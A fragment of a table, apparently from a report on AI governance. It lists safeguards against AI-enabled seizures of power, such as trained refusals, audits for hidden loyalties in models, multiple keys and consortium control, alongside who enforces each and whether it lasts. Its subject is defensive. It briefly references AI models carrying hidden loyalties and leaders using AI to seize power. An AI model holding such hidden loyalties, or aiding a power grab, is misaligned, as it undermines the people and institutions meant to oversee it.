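| Public benefit duty | Directors putting profit first | Shareholders who can sue | Yes, and it probably fails afterwards |
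| Refusals trained into the AI | Leaders ordering a seizure of power | The AI, until somebody retrains it | Yes, with outside control over retraining |
| Audits of models, data and code | Hidden loyalties | Auditors with full access | Yes, and again for each new model |
| Copies of the model held by others | Exclusive access | Whoever holds the copies | Yes, and it lasts until the copies are out of date |
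| One base model, several competing sellers | Racing, and dependence on one supplier | The state that grants the licences | Yes, though firms could keep models they already had |
| Several keys for major actions | One person acting alone | Independent key holders | Yes, and it must cover new chips too |
| Consortium of democracies | One company or country ruling alone | Members that hold weights, chips or keys | Yes, though members can settle the permanent terms later |
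| Assurances to outside countries | Outsiders' fear of losing their independence | Outsiders, using whatever they already hold | Yes, because later promises would be hard to believe |
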